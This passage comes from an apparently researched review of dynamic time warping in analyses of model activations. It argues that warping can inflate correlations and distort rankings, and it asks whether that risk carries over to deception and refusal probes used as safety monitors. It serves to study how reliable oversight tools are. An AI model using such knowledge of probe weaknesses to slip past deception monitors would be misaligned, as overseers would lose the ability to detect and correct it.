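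Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to speed differences, which are greater in longer movements. That is plausible, and chance matches are an unlikely explanation, because if a model's representations were unrelated to the movements, the two lists would overlap by about 0.17 percent on average, with or without DTW. However, the score also divides by a term that depends only on the movement lists. If DTW changed that term, every model's score would shift by the same factor even if the overlap didn't change. Reporting the plain overlap with and without DTW would separate these explanations.

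Results can also depend on the choice of horizon. For five systems tested on physical robots, Xie and colleagues report a correlation with success of 0.43 at a horizon of 7 steps, which they had specified in advance, and 0.83 at 110 steps, which they describe as exploratory.

Ranking language models by how well their probe scores agree across responses would usually be less reliable. Each model writes its own responses, so the alignment has to fit new warps for each model, and how much this inflates the correlation depends on the length and smoothness of that model's traces. Suppose the deception scores have a mean correlation of 0.10 across model A's responses and 0.05 across model B's. If warping adds 0.25 to both, A still ranks first, but the resulting correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 greatly overstate the agreement. If it adds 0.20 to A and 0.30 to B, the correlations become 0.30 and 0.35,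 and B ranks first.

### How close is this to safety probes?

Only Hsu and colleagues fitted a warp to language-model activations.

| Study | What set the alignment | What the study reports | Relevant control | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Number of steps in the text | How well activations separate right from wrong answers | Comparing answers to the same question | Blurring of events across slots |
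| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Length of the reasoning | How well activations predict tool use | A reading before the reasoning starts | Leaking of length through percentages |
| Hsu and colleagues | Activations at layer 10 or 20 | Similarity of activations across layers | Shuffled text positions | Inflation near the fitted layer |
| Garcés Arias | Coherence or diversity curve | Correlation of the distance with readers' ratings | Final values and equal text lengths | Loss of timing |
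| Xie and colleagues | Recorded robot movements | Overlap with model representations, and its correlation with success | The same score without DTW | Overstated absolute scores |

None of the five studies applies DTW to the scores of a deception, refusal or other safety probe, and none realigns the data behind an earlier safety finding to see whether the finding holds. The studies of self-correction and the value axis don't test this either, because they averaged activations around phrases in the text. These studies are too few to show how common flexible alignment is in safety research, or whether realignment has changed a safety finding elsewhere.

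The evidence that warping could mislead an analyst of safety probes is therefore indirect. Theory, simulations and cases from other sciences show that the errors can occur, but not how large they are in real probe scores. The speech study is the closest case, but the risk is probably greater for probe scores, because a probe reduces each token's activations to one number and unrelated tokens can easily have similar scores. A direct test could use responses in which the text shows where a refusal begins. Researchers would align the probe scores once at that point and once with DTW, then repeat the DTW analysis on comparable responses without a refusal.
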